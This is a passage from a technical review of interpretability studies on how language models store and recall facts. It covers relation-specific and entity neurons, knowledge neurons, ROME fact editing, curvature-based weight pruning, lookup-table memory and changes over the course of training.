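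### Recalling a fact or guessing from the name

Correct answers can be guesses too. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know where the author was born, or it may have inferred the country from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted such completions for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

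| Type of completion | How they identified it |
|---|---|
| Exact recall | A correct answer about a popular subject, stable across rewordings, with no hint in the name or wording |
| Heuristic | A stable answer about an invented subject, with one detectable hint, such as a Korean-sounding name |
| Guess | An answer of the right type that changes when the question is reworded |

They also included ordinary sentences that can be completed without recalling a fact. For each type, they used causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the subject's vectors and then restores one internal vector at a time to measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

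In causal tracing, feedforward layers in the middle of the network had a clear peak at the last subject token only for exact recall. For guesses, the late layers at the final token mattered most. Causal tracing found no decisive position for heuristics, but a logit lens analysis suggested that their answers come from the feedforward layers at the final token. Stopping the final token from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% in exact recall and 40% in guesses, but had little effect for heuristics.

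This supports the division between the two positions. An invented subject would get an answer of the right type from the late layers at the final token, with little contribution from the layers at its name. But some of the heuristics do use information about the subject. A model can predict "London" after "was born in" without any, but it needs the name to predict "South Korea" for someone with a Korean-sounding name. The second case is closer to what Google DeepMind's team calls a rule of thumb, since other people's names help to predict the answer.

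The comparison is also uneven because the exact-recall results for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, all about popular subjects, and the model tends to be more confident about them. Saynova and colleagues found that their results depend partly on how probable the answer is. They also tested only questions that begin with the subject, so the layers at the name could not yet have had any information about the relation.

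Their results are a reason for caution about earlier studies that selected examples by correctness alone. In an equal mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesses, the peak at the last subject token was still visible, although the heuristics and guesses don't show it when tested separately. Of 1,209 correct completions that researchers had often used to locate factual recall, 510 probably relied on heuristics, and 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. Geva and colleagues used the same collection of facts for their account of enrichment, and Saynova and colleagues largely confirm that account for exact recall.

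## What is lost when neurons are switched off or facts rewritten

If a model uses one rule for every capital, damaging that rule should cause errors on the capitals of both Poland and Japan. If it stores each answer separately, researchers should be able to remove Poland's capital and leave Japan's intact.

Damage to a whole relation is weak evidence that the model applies a general rule, because one neuron can serve many entities whose facts are stored separately, as Pythia's baseball neuron may do. Damage confined to one entity is harder to explain unless some parameters are fitted to that entity. Researchers have found both patterns, though mostly in different layers.

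### Neurons that matter for a whole relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They used 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, such as company CEOs, people's fathers and the constellations of stars. Capitals are not included because there are too few countries to provide that many facts.

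For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing. From the remaining facts, they kept those the model answered correctly and recorded each neuron's output, averaged over all the tokens of a prompt such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They scored each neuron by how well this average separated prompts about the relation from four times as many prompts about other relations. They counted the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.4% of those in the 7B model's feedforward layers, as specific to the relation. They treated every output of a feedforward weight matrix as a neuron, so not all of these are key-value pairs. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers.

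Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations in both models, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. The held-out facts share no entities with the facts used to find the neurons, so the neurons cannot simply be entries for particular companies or people. The drop in accuracy is what we would expect if the models applied a general rule.

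But only the 13B model's accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell to zero. The effect of switching off neurons also varied greatly between relations. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but with 50,000 neurons off, the model still named about 20% of people's occupations correctly.

Liu and colleagues also examined 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of them. It failed on the other 78 only when all 3,000 were off, so the additional neurons did not contain those facts by themselves. Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons tended to be more frequent in a large public text collection than facts that didn't, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, against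 0.11 in the 7B model). This difference could arise if answers are stored separately with different strengths, but a weakened rule could also fail first for rare entities if training had placed their vectors poorly.

A harder problem is that the neurons may only detect which attribute the prompt is about. The scoring method gives a high score to any neuron that distinguishes questions about CEOs from other questions, including one that responds to the word "CEO". Switching off such a neuron might stop the model from retrieving the right attribute, even if the model stores every CEO separately. Switching the neurons off usually also lowered accuracy on the same questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, so they do not depend on English wording alone. But the model could represent a request for a CEO in the same way across languages without using any shared step from company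 to CEO.

Some of the neurons may respond to the type of subject instead. All the subjects in the constellation relation are stars, and almost none of the comparison prompts mention a star, so a neuron that detects star names would score highly. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they searched for neurons specific to concepts. The neurons for the company CEO relation overlapped with those for the concept of companies, and the neurons for the company headquarters relation overlapped with those for cities. But most neurons were specific to either a relation or a concept, not both.

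The wrong answers could help separate these possibilities. A model that has lost the request might give a company's city when asked for its CEO, while one that has lost the step from company to CEO should still name a person. But Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy. They found that switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport also harmed answers about playing position, but not the reverse, perhaps because the model has to identify the sport first. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another. For example, both models became slightly better at naming companies' headquarters when the CEO neurons were switched off. This could be because those neurons promote a kind of answer that competes with the right one.

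### Neurons that matter for one entity

The strongest evidence for separate storage comes from neurons that each seem to represent a single entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) call them entity cells, after the neuroscience idea that a person might have one brain cell for their grandmother. They searched seven models for these cells, using 200 popular people, places, films and other entities.

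Their prompts mention one entity in connection with many attributes, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation differed from its average on 399 general prompts, in standard deviations. With z for this difference, they ranked the neurons by

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highest if it responds strongly to the name, and by nearly the same amount whichever attribute the prompt mentions. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of entities. For Poland, it was neuron 7,987 in layer 4, counting from zero.

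To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, including Poland's but not China's, scaling greatly reduced recall about the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model generally.

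Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 does more than switch the neuron off, because it reverses the output and triples its size. Suppose the neuron normally adds 1 unit in the direction that identifies Obama and other neurons add 2. Setting the neuron to zero leaves 2 units, which may be enough to identify him. Multiplying its output by −3 leaves 2 − 3 = −1, which also cancels what the other neurons contributed. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron's output is specific to Obama, but not that the model depends on that neuron alone.

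A second experiment tested whether activating one neuron is enough for the model to recall a fact about an entity. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the placeholder an average entity's vector. They set the chosen entity's neuron to a high value at that position. They used 109 questions for which the model, given the real name, ranked the first token of the right answer among its top five predictions. That token returned to the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. Activating several neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

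They chose the most effective strength for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and acknowledge that this makes the result somewhat optimistic. Even so, the contrast with the wrong neurons is strong evidence that a single value vector can point to one entity.

This neuron may write only Obama's identity, from which later layers retrieve his wife's name. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to facts spread over other parts of the model. The result fits per-entity lookup in the early layers, but the later step from Obama to his wife could be a second lookup or a general selector.

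### Names, spellings and popularity

The neurons respond to more than one spelling of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. The short and full names of the FBI also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that a neuron's key matches a representation of the entity that the model has already partly built.

Some neurons on the published list are also less selective. Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond mainly to that word. But names that end in the same word don't always share a neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

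Google DeepMind's team found no such neuron for Michael Jordan when they switched off Pythia's neurons one at a time, because different neurons mattered for different facts about him. The two results come from different models and different tests. Yona and colleagues reversed and amplified neurons, which can reveal an effect that other neurons would hide if one were only switched off.

Multi-token names may also be harder to assign to one neuron. On the list, 11 of the 16 people with one-word names passed the suppression test, compared with 15 of the 32 with longer names. The task is easier when a surname nearly identifies the person, as "Obama" does, but Will Smith and Michael Jackson, whose surnames are common, also passed. So a single neuron can sometimes distinguish a famous person from others with the same surname, perhaps with help from earlier attention layers.

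The results depend heavily on the model. An injection counted as successful here if it restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperformed the controls.

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

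In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same neuron, so the pattern survives further training, but it is weaker in Qwen3-8B. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5, but they didn't test this. In OLMo, far fewer neurons pass the suppression test, but a slightly larger share of them work when injected (62% against 57%). Recall about the control entity also fell in OLMo, which makes its suppression results less clean.

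Yona and colleagues report that popular entities have such neurons more often. A plausible reason is that neurons are limited. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000, far fewer than the number of people, places and works mentioned in a large model's training text. A neuron devoted to Obama improves predictions in far more texts than one devoted to an obscure athlete would, so less familiar names would have to share neurons, as the athletes in Pythia seem to do. But all 200 entities in the main test were popular, so it can't show how quickly the effect weakens for rarer ones.

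### Knowledge neurons and single facts

Earlier work looked for something even more specific than an entity, namely the neurons for one fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for feedforward neurons that express a particular fact. To find them, they gave the model several prompts for the same fact and scored each neuron by

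score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

Here a is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. If only this neuron changes, the integral gives exactly P(a) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. The method looks for the neurons whose removal would lower this probability most, and usually selects two to five per fact. Ordinary sentences that strongly activated these neurons tended to express the fact.

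Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second neuron made many other plural words less likely too, including "both" and "several". That neuron is used with many different nouns, so the method can find a general pattern as easily as a stored fact. Finding a few important neurons for "Warsaw" is therefore not evidence that they are specific to Poland.

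The neurons also had too little influence to determine most answers. Switching off the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which changing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data. If those few neurons stored the complete fact, changing them should work much more often.

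### What a rewritten fact can show

Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, is much more reliable. It came out of causal tracing, which had suggested that middle feedforward layers recall a fact and later attention copies it to the final token. ROME changes the second weight matrix V of one such layer. Let a = σ(Kx) be the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Canada", so that the layer's output there is V·a. An optimisation procedure first finds an output v* that makes the model name Rome as Canada's capital. ROME then replaces V with

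V_new = V + (v* − V·a)·uᵀ, where uᵀ·a = 1

For Canada, the new output is V·a + (v* − V·a) = v*, as intended. For another country, with activations a′, the output changes by (uᵀ·a′)·(v* − V·a). ROME chooses u to keep this change small for typical inputs, so the model can still give Paris as the capital of France. The edit has rank one because every column of the matrix it adds is a multiple of the same vector, v* − V·a.

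A successful edit shows that this layer can store a separate answer for one country and that later layers will use it, but not where the original answer came from. The equations work for any matrix V, so even if the layer had stored nothing about Canada and added exactly the same relation vector for every country, the edit would still create an exception for Canada.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of causal tracing with the effects of ROME edits and found discrepancies. A successful edit in a particular layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer originally recalled the fact. Swapping fact-storing layers in small transformers supports a stronger conclusion, because researchers built those layers to hold the facts.

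Niu and colleagues found that the editing method ROME produced the requested answer at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but the change often didn't extend to closely related statements. One edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Success rates were much lower for reversed statements and synonyms than for the edited statement.

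They conclude that feedforward layers store patterns of words rather than knowledge. Whether that follows depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Changing the entry for "Canada" in a lookup table would also leave answers to questions that start from "Rome" unchanged, because Rome has its own entry. The failure is evidence against a single record that the model can read in both directions, but not against lookup in one direction. The toothache example is more of a problem for lookup by entity, since a key for the condition should match both of its names, just as Obama's neuron responds to misspellings. It could also mean that the edit matches its original subject more narrowly than the keys the model learned in training.

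### Weight directions that few texts use

Researchers can remove everything in a weight matrix that matters for only a few texts, rather than choosing neurons for particular facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply prediction errors increase when the weights change in a given direction. A direction needed to recite one passage has high curvature for that passage but almost none for other texts, so its average curvature across texts is low, while directions needed for many texts have a high average.

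They estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. For a weight matrix W, they collected its inputs x and the gradients g at its output, and calculated

A = average of x·xᵀ
G = average of g·gᵀ

Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i those of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. The matrix can then be written as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ (u_iᵀ·W·v_j)·u_i·v_jᵀ

The estimated curvature of each piece is λ_i·μ_j. It is large if texts often activate the input direction v_j and the loss is sensitive to the output direction u_i. In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this for two weight matrices in each of feedforward layers 23 to 25, out of 32 layers. The effects differed greatly between abilities:

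| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Factual recall thus fell between reasoning and recitation. The model did get somewhat worse in general, as its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. But general damage doesn't explain why it could still answer questions from a supplied text almost as well as before. Recalling facts must rely more on weight directions that the model uses for few other texts.

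The effect on factual recall varied widely between relations. Accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on frequent relations, such as the largest city of a country, changed by a few points at most. The edited model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". These differences resemble the results for affine maps in GPT-J, which worked well for countries' largest cities and capitals but almost never for CEOs. They suggest that the model relies more on the weights' shared structure to recall facts about countries than to recall facts about CEOs.

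Frequency could also explain this result. Curvature is averaged over ordinary text, which mentions France far more often than most companies, so a separate entry for France could have high average curvature simply because the model uses it so often. That entry would survive the deletion along with the general mechanisms, while equally specific entries for companies would disappear. Comparing frequent and rare countries within the same relation would help separate the two explanations.

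The edit also did not change the early layers, where Pythia assembles athletes' names and Qwen2.5 has its entity neurons. If Poland's vector already contains "Warsaw" when it leaves those layers, removing directions from layers 23 to 25 will not delete it. Merullo and colleagues add that rarely used directions could also belong to precise mechanisms that few texts require, such as, perhaps, arithmetic, rather than to memorised entries. In one problem, the edited model wrote out all the right steps but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

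### A separate table for word sequences

If early feedforward layers spend much of their capacity looking up names, a designer could move that work to a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built this way. At each position, its Engram module uses a fixed formula to convert the last two tokens, and the last three, into addresses in a large table of learned vectors. It scales the retrieved vector by a gate between 0 and 1, depending on how well the vector fits the context, and adds the result to the residual stream. For "Michael Jordan", one table lookup can supply what would otherwise take several layers to compute.

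Cheng and colleagues use an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales" to show how a model without a table needs several layers to assemble a name. At the last token, the model's vector first represented only Wales, then an unspecified Princess of Wales, and Diana herself only at layer 6. In tests with a single module in a 12-layer model, the table worked best at layer 2. It evidently helps most when it comes before the layers that would otherwise assemble the name.

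The largest comparison used two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same amount of computation per token. One of them had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table, at layers 2 and 15. When the researchers switched off the table after training, scores on factual questions fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

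The result also has a simpler explanation. Without the table, the model may no longer recognise the names in a question, so it can't retrieve facts about them, no matter where those facts are stored. Reading comprehension would suffer less because the answer is in the supplied text. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the rest of the model was never trained to work without the table.

The comparison with the ordinary model supports this more cautious reading. Adding the table raised accuracy from 50.9% to 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity. The table seems to free the early layers for other work rather than mainly storing more facts, which we would expect to help most on factual questions. In one comparison of internal vectors,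 those at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

A table with such short keys is also better suited to names than to most facts. It could store "Warsaw" under the three words "capital of Poland", but not under a longer question in which the country and the request for its capital are far apart. The experiment is good evidence that literal lookup can take over part of the work of early layers. It doesn't show that ordinary feedforward layers do that work this way, or that the later step from country to capital is also a lookup.

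### Feedforward layers during training

The order in which general and specific components appear during training also provides evidence. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined the final OLMo-7B model and 40 versions saved during the first third of its training. They used ten relations, including capitals, with 12 to 20 facts each. For every token, they traced which attention heads and feedforward layers contributed substantially to the model's prediction.

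They called a component general if it contributed to tokens throughout the sentences, and an entity component if it contributed mainly to subjects and answers. Relation-answer components contributed to the answers of one relation, and fact-answer components to the answer of one fact. A pure relation vector should come from relation-answer components. Stored answers might come from fact-answer components, but only if each component contributed to few enough facts.

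Most feedforward layers were general early in training. Many became relation-answer components after about 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but layers rarely kept a specialised role for long and usually became general again. Attention heads changed roles far more often, especially those that contributed to single facts.

The timing fits the idea that feedforward layers learn something specific to a relation as the model learns its facts. But Hakimi and colleagues classified whole feedforward layers, each with thousands of neurons. A layer with a separate neuron for every country would contribute to every capital, so it would look like a relation-answer component, just like a layer with one shared vector. They acknowledge that grouping so many neurons makes a layer more likely to appear general, and that their high threshold for feedforward layers may add to this effect. Repeating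 the analysis for single neurons, and switching them off at each stage of training, would show whether the model loses all its capitals or only Warsaw when one neuron is off.
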